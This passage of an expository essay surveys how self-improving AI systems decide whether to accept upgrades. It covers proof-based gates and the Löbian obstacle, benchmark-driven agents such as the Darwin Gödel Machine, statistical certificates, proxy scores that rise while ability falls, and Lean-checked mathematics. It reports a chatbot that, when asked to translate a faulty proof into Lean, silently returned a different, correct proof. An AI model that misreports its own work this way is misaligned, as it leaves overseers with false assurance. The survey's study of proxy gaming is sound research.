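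Such a gate can accept worthwhile upgrades. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, studies an agent that repairs small logic programs. The larger programs have eight inputs and seven operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR, giving 3^7 = 2,187 candidates. A basic agent proposes candidates in a fixed order until a checker accepts one. An improved agent uses the same order but stores every counterexample from the checker and skips any candidate that a stored counterexample rules out. Lu proves that the improved agent always finds the same first correct program as the basic agent and never makes more calls to the checker. In his runs, it averaged about 10 calls, compared with 1,094 for the basic agent. The theorem doesn't cover total running time, because skipping candidates also takes computation.

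Lu also proves that an agent permitted to change more operators can compute a function that no program could compute under the old permissions. But he notes that proofs about which tasks a successor can accept don't show that it will do better in use. Showing that takes separate evidence about how well test results carry over.

The price of demanding proofs is that the gate cannot be complete. Moser and colleagues derive this from the fact that a computer can list every pair (p, q) the gate would ever accept, simply by going through all possible proofs. If the gate missed nothing, the list would eventually include every improvement. We could then choose a program q with J(q) = 1 and find the score of any program p by doing two things at once:

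- run p, which will eventually output 1 if J(p) = 1;
- watch the list, on which (p, q) will eventually appear if J(p) = 0.

One of these must happen, so we would have an algorithm that computes J for every program, which Rice's theorem rules out. The gate must also miss infinitely many improvements, because if it missed only finitely many, someone could add those to the list by hand and the same contradiction would follow.

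With this score, the gate misses an improvement only when it cannot prove that the old program fails. If it can prove that p never outputs 1, a record of q's run completes the proof that q is better. With a score that requires correct answers on infinitely many inputs, the gate may also be unable to prove that the new program succeeds.

We can't infer from the infinite number of missed upgrades how many of them engineers would actually propose. Engineers can write programs with proof in mind, as the designers of verified compilers do. Schmidhuber argues in defence that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This underrates humans, who constantly adopt software changes because they do well in tests, without any proof that they are useful. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a later system, likewise relies on tests instead of proofs.

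### Time limits and finite lists

Both guarantees hold again if the gate considers a finite number of candidates and gives each a limited time. Moser and colleagues replace J with a bounded score J_T, which is 1 only if the program outputs 1 within T steps. With T set to a million and a list of 50 candidates, the gate runs the old program for up to a million steps, then each candidate for up to a million. It returns the first candidate with a higher score than the old program, or reports that there is none. Generating each candidate is also time-limited, so the gate can't get stuck waiting for one. Running the programs takes at most 51 million steps. The gate never accepts a candidate that fails to raise J_T, and it finds an improvement whenever one is on the list and is generated in time.

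The contrary candidate is now harmless. To compute the gate's verdict, it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps because the gate runs programs for up to T steps each. The candidate therefore runs out of time and scores 0. The limits can differ between upgrades, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, provided the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite and the probabilities and rewards are known fractions. The gate can then calculate the expected reward exactly by going through every possible history. This may be possible only in principle. With ten possible observations at each of 20 steps, there are up to 10^20 histories, and going through them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

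J_T is also only a proxy for the original score J. A program that outputs 1 after T + 1 steps succeeds under J but gets no credit under J_T. For scores that count successes over several inputs, Moser and colleagues construct a chain of accepted updates in which the number of successes within the time limit rises while the total number falls.

### Reasoning about a smarter successor

A gate can run candidates only if it has the resources to do so. An agent choosing a permanent successor can't first run that successor in every situation it may face. As Kumar and Fallenstein pointed out, an agent that could predict all its successor's answers would already have them. This is the *Vingean principle*, named after Vernor Vinge, the writer and mathematician who emphasised how hard it is for people to foresee what a smarter-than-human mind would do.

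The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, were in this position. They could not have predicted its moves unless they could play chess as well as it did. But as Arbital's *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a system whose exact outputs one cannot predict.

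In formal work on the subject, this becomes a rule that a successor's actions may be mentioned only inside a quantifier, a phrase such as "for every situation". The rule allows "In every position it will choose the move that its search rates highest" but not "In this position it will move the rook". In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want such reasoning to be reliable even if the successor is far more intelligent than the agent that builds it.

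If the successor also acts only on proofs, it will have proved that any action it takes is good. The builder still has to infer from this that the action will be good, and there is a logical obstacle to that inference.

### The Löbian obstacle

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine an agent of the kind that Kumar and Fallenstein later used in Botworld. After an observation o, it takes a suggested action a only with a valid proof in a formal system T that

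EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o)),

where EU is expected utility and fallback(o) is a safe default action. T might be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

Let a be the action of replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, which has its own fallback and uses a formal system T′. The argument for approving the replacement goes like this:

1. The successor's fallback would do at least as well on average as the agent's own.
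2. Whatever the successor observes, it will either use its fallback or act on a proof in T′ that its action is at least as good.
3. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good, then it is at least as good.
4. So the successor will always do at least as well as its fallback, and the replacement is no worse than the agent's default.

The agent can establish step 1 from what it knows about the environment, and step 2 by reading the successor's code. Step 3 requires T to prove, for statements φ about such actions, that

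if T′ proves φ, then φ is true.

The natural choice is for the successor to keep the same formal system, so that T′ = T. But by *Löb's theorem*, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T can prove φ. To complete step 3, T would have to prove outright that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. If a robot's fallback is to stand still, T would have to prove that driving off a cliff is no worse. If T could prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ, it could do so for "0 = 1" and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that.

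With ZFC as T, step 3 fails and the agent can't approve the change. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *Löbian obstacle*, following Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who described it in 2013. It blocks even obviously safe rewrites. The agent can accept a proof that it can see, since it can check each line and draw the same conclusion. But it has no general reason to trust proofs that the successor hasn't yet written, and the Vingean principle means that it can't inspect them all in advance.

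Fallenstein and Soares show that the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. It can't prove that a successor with the same axioms is consistent. It also can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent, so it's hard for it to evaluate the alternative of leaving p unchanged. An inconsistent machine can prove anything, so if left unchanged it might happen to adopt the best program there is. The machine therefore can't prove that any particular switch is strictly better than leaving p unchanged.

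Schmidhuber gives examples in which target theorems are easy to prove. In one, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever, but its initial program begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. A proof that it should interrupt this phase and start pressing doesn't need to consider what a longer search would find, because nothing could beat pressing from now on. He also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. That looks harder, because finding proofs sooner is an advantage only if the resulting rewrites are good, which the machine cannot prove in general.

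### The danger of trusting too much

Adding the missing principle to the agent's axioms leads to disaster, as Löb's theorem implies. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this without formal logic. In their example, an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step.

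The agent reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it does nothing now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button, a problem called the *procrastination paradox*.

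An agent that reasons in ZFC presses the button because it can't prove that its future proofs are trustworthy and so can't justify delaying. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents it from putting off the task forever. Any way of overcoming the obstacle has to let the agent approve safe successors while still preventing endless delay.

### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff discussed a sequence of formal systems in which T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the principle that whatever T₆ proves is true, which step 3 requires. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and has to stop. Starting at T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ would allow a million rewrites, yet every successor, though meant as an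 upgrade, would still have a weaker proof system than the version that built it.

Fallenstein found a more promising arrangement. It is an infinite sequence of formal systems that prove only truths, in which each system can trust the next. An agent that moves up the sequence never runs out of rewrites. Each system trusts the next only on statements of the form "for every number ℓ, ψ holds", where a computer can check ψ for each ℓ. "Up to time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world" can serve as ψ if the environment is computable. "Someone will press the button eventually" doesn't have this form, since no check up to a fixed time can refute it.

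Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of expected utility can often be put into the right form. They give later rewards less and less weight, so that the total after any time has a known upper limit. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every pair of times, the first plan's rewards up to one time plus the upper limit on its later rewards are at least the second plan's rewards up to the other time. If the rewards and weights are computable fractions, a computer can check each pair.

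Some limit on the trust is unavoidable. *The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each system in an infinite sequence proves, without restriction, that the next proves only truths, then every system in the sequence has only *nonstandard models*. This means that its axioms don't hold for the ordinary whole numbers, only for structures with extra, infinitely large "numbers". Such a system could prove that someone presses the button at some step n, even though no ordinary number n makes that true.

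Another suggestion, from the discussion of *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, is to prove less about the successor. The agent would prove only that its successor acts solely on proofs of safety in T and builds only versions with the same restriction. This avoids step 3, because the agent no longer has to show that the successor's proofs are true. If the designers trust T, they have reason to trust every version. The drawback, also raised in that discussion, is that no version can ever improve its basic logic, so the gate would exclude some of the deepest changes to how a system reasons.

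*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* disputes that there is a problem. It treats the claim that provable statements are true as part of an agent's interpretation of its logic, which lies outside the logic itself. Humans use formalisable reasoning without first proving it trustworthy, so an artificial agent might do the same. One objection in the discussion is that it is unclear how a new interpretation of Löb's theorem would help. It wouldn't help with the gates described here, because they accept an upgrade only with a formal proof, and an agent that trusts its logic for other reasons still doesn't have one.

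*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. The paper sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their important properties from one version to the next. But giving up certainty doesn't remove every difficulty. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, partly to get around the obstacle, and Fallenstein found that it was still vulnerable to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

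## Accepting an upgrade when it scores higher on tests

Engineers who build self-improving systems today usually run the old and new versions on the same tasks and keep the new one if it scores higher, rather than wait for a proof. They are relying on a *proxy score*, a computable measure used in place of the quality they care about. To compute it, they must specify everything that "better on average" leaves open, so they replace the distribution D with a list of tasks, t with a timeout, and u with an automatic check of each answer.

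*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 recent papers, defines a self-improving system as one that helps to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, "where 'better' is defined by some evaluator". Nearly all the surveyed work improves a system against a fixed evaluator. The survey reports that training on self-generated data works for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, and degrades where no such check exists.

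### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites its own code but replaced the proof with a benchmark. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model surrounded by software that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change, so each upgrade is a change to the surrounding software. One round works like this:

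1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High-scoring agents with few children are the most likely choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent goes through the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive.

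An agent can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent, because a mediocre agent may have an excellent descendant several generations later. The score therefore mainly determines which agents have descendants.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 per cent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a step for reviewing proposed solutions. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the modifications, or when each agent could build only on the latest version. Many of the new features also helped with other models and benchmarks, which suggests that they weren't just tailored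 to one set of tests.

Zhang and colleagues say this approach assumes that a higher benchmark score indicates better coding, and that better coding makes an agent better at improving itself.

The first part of the assumption depends on the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the full 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research institute, now rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

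Many of the tests were thus too strong as specifications. Neither the faulty tests nor memorized training data explains the rise from 20 to 50 per cent, since the faulty tests count against the old and new agents alike and both agents relied on the same model. The faulty tests matter more for later upgrades, because once an agent solves most of the sound problems, the main way left to raise its score is to guess what those tests require.

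### Good agents with poor descendants

The second part of the assumption looks plausible because an agent improves itself by writing code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing agents' scores with how good their descendants became. They call an agent and all its descendants a *clade*, a term from biology. An agent's *clade-metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best member of its clade when the search ends.

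Two earlier self-improvement methods, one of them the Darwin Gödel Machine, choose parent agents by the agents' own scores. Across the two methods and two benchmarks, the correlation between these scores and clade-metaproductivity was only 0.27 to 0.44. Even at 0.44, the scores account for less than a fifth of the variation in clade-metaproductivity.

Wang and colleagues instead estimate an agent's potential by pooling all the test results in its clade. In the following example, agent A scores higher, but B is the better choice of parent.

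| | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 of 100 | 90 of 200 | 47% |
| Agent B | 40 of 100 | 120 of 200 | 53% |

This estimate correlated with clade-metaproductivity at 0.78 and 0.63 on the two benchmarks. A search guided by it found an agent that scored 56.67 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while the older methods reached 53.33 and 50 per cent and used more computing time.

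They also prove that a system with access to the true clade-metaproductivity could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. In practice, the estimate comes too late to help decide whether to accept a brand-new agent, which has no descendants and so has only its own score. Clade-metaproductivity also measures success by the same benchmark, though it takes the scores of an agent's descendants into account.

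### Separating progress from luck

A new version may also score higher by chance. Language models answer partly at random, and a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that matter. If twenty candidates are exactly as good as the current version, a rule that accepts any higher score will accept nearly half of them. It will also sometimes accept a version that is slightly worse.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the proof that the Gödel machine requires with a statistical certificate. The designers first fix a distribution P of test examples and a score r between 0 and 1. The quality U(s) of a system s is its average score over P.

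The gate should replace s with a candidate c only when there is strong evidence that U(c) > U(s). It can use old test results to pick a promising candidate, but must then freeze that candidate and compare it with s on newly drawn examples.

One of their tests uses only the examples that exactly one version gets right. Let W be the number that only the candidate gets right, and L the number that only the current version gets right. If the candidate is no better, W should tend to be no higher than the number of heads in W + L tosses of a fair coin. The gate accepts the candidate if the chance of at least W heads is at most a limit α.

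Suppose W = 15 and L = 5. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is about 0.021, so the candidate passes if α is 0.025.

If every test used the same α, mistakes would add up over a long series of upgrades. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a total error budget δ among the attempts, for example by giving attempt k the limit

α_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

With δ = 0.05, the first three limits are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. The limits add up to no more than 0.05 over any number of attempts, so the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5 per cent. The 15-to-5 result would pass on the first attempt but fail on the second.

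Wu and colleagues tried such a gate on a program that computes integrals with an adjustable number of steps. They ran 2,000 series of 40 proposed changes each. A gate that accepted any candidate with a higher score on eight examples made at least one mistake in 76.5 per cent of the series. The certified gate made none and ended with a slightly better program, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. A simpler gate that used α = 0.05 every time also made no mistakes, with fewer comparisons than the certified gate. The experiment supports testing on fresh examples, but it doesn't show that a shared budget is necessary.

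They then used certificates while training an image classifier. The first candidate corrected 3,941 of the current version's errors and introduced 954 new ones, so the gate accepted it. The second had scored 0.4 points higher during development, but in the fresh comparison it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the gate rejected it.

Strict limits also make the gate miss real improvements. In a simulation with at most 512 comparisons, Wu and colleagues found that a candidate with a modest real advantage had a 29 per cent chance of being accepted at α = 0.05, but under 5 per cent at the stricter limit for the tenth attempt. No valid test with that stricter limit and the same number of comparisons could have raised the chance above 15 per cent.

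*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents a gate called TRUST, which limits the expected share of accepted updates that lower the true average score by ε or more. This is a weaker guarantee than avoiding every mistake, so TRUST accepts more upgrades.

The test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and, on each task, bets that the candidate's loss is smaller than ε. If the loss is in fact ε or more, the gambler can't expect to make money, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α. The gate accepts the candidate if the gambler reaches that sum before the tasks run out.

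The limit α rises with each accepted update, because one more mistake would then make up a smaller share of the accepted updates. Suppose a total budget of 0.30 is divided equally over 30 rounds. The first candidate has to meet α = 0.01, so the gambler must reach 100 dollars. After R accepted updates, the limit is 0.01 × (R + 1), so after four the gambler needs only 20 dollars. A language model also shifts some of the budget towards candidates that look promising. The guarantee holds even if the model allocates the budget badly, because the total stays the same.

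Gao and colleagues compared gates on three benchmarks with two language models. When a gate accepted any update that scored higher, an average of 45.59 per cent of the accepted updates did not improve performance on held-out tasks. With TRUST, the average was 2.78 per cent. Of two gates based on Wu and colleagues' method, one accepted only three updates across all the runs and the other accepted none.

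The difference in final performance was much smaller. TRUST gained 24.8 points on average and the simple gate gained 23.6. The simple gate finished ahead in two of the six settings. TRUST accepted only about 11 to 21 per cent of the real improvements. Its main practical advantage was that its performance almost never fell along the way.

TRUST's formal guarantee is also weaker than these results suggest. The experiments set ε at 0.10, so an update that lowers the score by 9 points doesn't count as a mistake, and the guarantee allows several such updates in a row. TRUST also reuses its test tasks from round to round. Its correction for this is valid only if the resulting bias stays below a limit the designers must choose, and Gao and colleagues don't say how to find that limit from data.

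Some self-modifications make overfitting harder to control. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever that improves its results. With degree 9, it can reproduce any labelling of ten points, including a random one, so a perfect fit to ten points is no evidence that it has learned anything. They prove that a self-modifying system keeps a guarantee of learning from limited data, whatever the data's distribution, only if one fixed limit applies to the flexibility of every model it could reach. Their rule for accepting a modification therefore requires a clear gain on separate test data and caps flexibility according to the amount of training data.

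These certificates all apply only to the chosen score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework "cannot repair a misspecified objective". If P is half algebra and the system's real work is mostly geometry, a gate can correctly certify that a change raises the score even though it makes the system worse at its real work. More test examples make the certificate more reliable but don't make P or r more appropriate.

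### Rising scores and falling ability

A series of updates that each raise a proxy score can make a system steadily worse, even when none of the gains are due to luck. Moser and colleagues constructed such a series for a time-limited score. With six tasks and a limit of T steps per task, the *timed score* is the number of tasks a program solves within T steps, and the *true score* is the number it solves at all.

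The first program solves all six tasks but wastes T + 1 steps on each before answering. Each update makes the program fast on one task but unable to solve another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

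A gate that measures the timed score perfectly accepts all three updates. The task lost in each update was already too slow to count, so losing it doesn't lower the timed score. The same construction works for any even number of tasks.

The earlier safeguards don't catch this loss, which can happen without anyone trying to deceive the gate. A statistical certificate guards against sampling error, but there is none here because the gate runs every task. Each version also passes the non-regression check, since it still solves every task that its predecessor solved in time.

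Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the usual step limit so that testing stays fast, and occasionally testing with a much longer one. With a limit above 2T + 1 steps, the slow successes count again, and the scores are 6, 5, 4 and 3. If the engineers have kept the original program, they can go back to it. Tasks that take longer than the new limit still don't count toward the score, though. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast ability could decline if whatever proposes the updates adapts to the schedule of long tests.

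### Whether tests measure reasoning

The true score in that example is well defined, but it's less clear what a score on a test of "reasoning" or "understanding" is supposed to approximate. Psychologists call this a question of *construct validity*, whether a test measures the quality it is named after.

For *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Most defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. School mathematics problems require reading, arithmetic and planning, so a higher score on a "reasoning" benchmark made of them might come from better arithmetic alone. A rule that accepts upgrades with higher scores on that benchmark would accept this one whether or not reasoning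 had improved.

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why a test that works for people may fail for a machine. Treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that classifies every possible example, and let f* be the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. An examiner can therefore look for a small set S of questions, called a *keystone*, such that

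if f is an interpretation a person might have, and f agrees with f* on S, then f = f*.

A person who passes S understands the concept, but a machine may pass S with an interpretation that no person would have. Its passing then doesn't prove that it understands the rest of the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed to recognise examples of it at a rate of 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The failure rate was 0.40 both for writing examples and for editing them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with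 a word that didn't rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't rhyme.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Mancoridis and colleagues found the failures by testing, so broader tests that ask a system to use a concept as well as define it would help. But a broader test is still finite, and passing it shows understanding only if one knows what kinds of misunderstanding to expect. An upgrade may change those kinds, so a test that was informative about the old version may not be informative about the new one.

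A system can also reach right answers by wrong reasoning. Someone who simplifies fractions by crossing out a digit that appears above and below the line gets 16/64 = 1/4, 19/95 = 1/5, 26/65 = 2/5 and 49/98 = 4/8, which are all correct. The method would score 100 per cent on a test made up of those four fractions, even though it wrongly turns 12/24 into 1/4.

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared language models rewarded for correct final answers with models rewarded for correct steps on school mathematics problems. Both groups gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the models rewarded only for answers made more faulty steps. Among solutions with correct answers, the best method reduced reasoning errors to 3.4 per cent, from a previous best of 14.0 per cent. An acceptance test that checked only final answers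 would have missed most of this improvement.

Faulty reasoning is harmless on a fixed list of tasks if the answers are right. It is no longer harmless when people use the system on other tasks, as with 12/24, or when they need the reasoning itself, as in a mathematical proof.

### Replacing a proxy that has stopped working

Defenders of testing can answer that engineers don't have to trust one score forever. They can compare it with other results and switch to a different test when the two diverge.

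The causes of a divergence are sometimes easy to find. *AgentGA* (2026) describes a system that evolves programs for machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. The system selects programs by their development score on data held back from the training set, and does not use Kaggle's leaderboard at any point during the search. In the two best-ranked series of programs, 20 of 31 steps moved up the leaderboard and 6 moved down.

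In the two worst-ranked series, the development score rose as well, but the held-back data differed from the competition's test data. One competition tested predictions for a later period than the training data covered, while the development score used randomly chosen rows from the training period. In the other, 51 per cent of a random held-back sample had exact duplicates in the remaining training data, so a program could score well by memorising them. Once someone notices such a mismatch, they can often construct a better development score easily.

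*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated system detected the problem on its own. The system further trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each round, eight identical agents tested changes to the training data and methods. Another agent then compared their results with the competition's leaderboard and wrote the search policy for the next round.

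| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

For two rounds, the overall development score and the leaderboard score rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on puzzles about equations, which looked like the model's main weakness, and raised its score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score jumped, but the leaderboard score barely moved. When an agent gave the equations less weight in training, the model did worse on them, but its leaderboard score did not fall.

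The system then stopped trying to raise its development score and looked for changes that might lower it while improving the leaderboard result, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The fourth round produced the best leaderboard score of the run, 0.86, when the top human entry had 0.87. A gate that required a higher development score would have rejected that model and kept the one from round 3.

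Shi and colleagues present this as evidence that an automated loop can change "what counted as evidence". The episode shows that such a system can detect a failing proxy and stop pursuing it. But it is a single run that nobody has repeated, and the final gain on the leaderboard was only 0.01. The designers also chose in advance which score the system would rely on. They gave it rules it couldn't edit, which made the leaderboard authoritative and required it to monitor the gap between the two scores.

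The leaderboard is also a proxy. The system adjusted its search after checking the leaderboard each round, so over a longer run the system could start to fit the leaderboard as it had fitted the development score. Detecting that would take a third measure that the designers trusted more. Competition organisers decide which measure is final, but for an upgrade meant to improve reasoning in general, the designers would have to decide that themselves.

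## Ways to narrow the gap: checking answers, limiting the whole system, generating specifications

Designers who lack a measure of reasoning they trust can sometimes have a computer check the system's answers instead. People can then rely on the answers that pass without knowing whether the system reasons well.

A *checker* for a question is a program that accepts an answer only if it is correct. Engineers can put a reasoner inside a wrapper that returns the reasoner's answer if the checker accepts it and "don't know" if it doesn't. The wrapper never returns a wrong answer. The proof of this relies only on the definition of the checker, so it still holds after engineers retrain the reasoner, give it new concepts or replace it with something they don't understand. The short program that guards commands in Botworld works on the same principle.

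Checking answers works well for mathematical proofs. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has a small core program called the *kernel*, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search found the proof.

### Lean proofs in OpenAI's mathematics release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They concern 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA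 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing the repository, reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version.

The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A finished Lean proof can't contain a false step of this kind, because the kernel would reject it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he is concerned about the proofs that Lean has not yet verified, which make up more than half of the total.

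Readers of a formalised result can skip the proof, but they still have to read the statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that the kernel checks proofs and not statements, so a valid proof may establish something other than the intended claim. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean as "for every even n > 2, there are a prime p and a whole number q with p + q = n", forgetting to require that q is prime. Then p = 2 and q = n − 2 always work, and the kernel will accept a proof of a few lines that doesn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

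Real errors are harder to spot. *EconCSLib* (2026), which describes a Lean library for research in economics and computation, reports that the most common problem its makers have found is a formal statement that doesn't match the source paper's claim. Sometimes the Lean theorem assumes something it should prove. A theorem of the form "if H, then C" is easy to prove if H already contains the difficult part of C. Reviewers see the two statements side by side, along with a translation of the Lean version into ordinary notation by a language model that hasn't seen the paper. If the translation differs from the paper's claim, there may be an error.

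This matching takes up a growing share of the work. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) identifies it as a second bottleneck, emerging as language models make Lean code easier to produce. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) examines ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, and also relies on people to establish what each formal proposition means.

### When the written argument and the Lean proof differ

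Even when the statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time, and published a Lean version with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two.

They start with a school-level example. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave a chatbot a faulty proof of this that factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 that product is −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked the chatbot to translate the proof into Lean, it returned a different proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original proof was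 sound.

The Navier–Stokes paper has similar mismatches. In one lemma, the paper claims to control the first m derivatives of a solution using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The written and Lean proofs sum different series at this point, one shrinking with the third power of the frequency and the other with the fourth.

Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does represent a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI responds that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore better supported than the written proof. The Lean check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn from the written argument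 or judge its reasoning, because Lean has checked a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving the ambiguities in ordinary language is harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, their argument concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often a translator will fail on ordinary papers. Their examples are better evidence that translators fail in practice.

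A Lean check also doesn't show whether a result is worth having. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. Only seven struck him as relevant, and only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that a formalisation establishes neither novelty nor importance. Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the problems seemed too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. If so, choosing the problems was part of the model's reasoning, and a proof checker can't evaluate that choice.

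### Correct answers from a worse reasoner

The wrapper's guarantee holds for every S, including bad ones. If a reasoner answered every question with a random string of letters, the wrapper would almost always output "don't know" and would never output a wrong answer. So checking answers keeps an upgrade from causing wrong answers, but doesn't show that it is an improvement. To show that, someone has to compare which questions each version answers and how quickly.

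OpenAI released its model's verified successes, but Sutherland argued that the company should also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. Anyone comparing the model with a successor would need that list to calculate the model's success rate.

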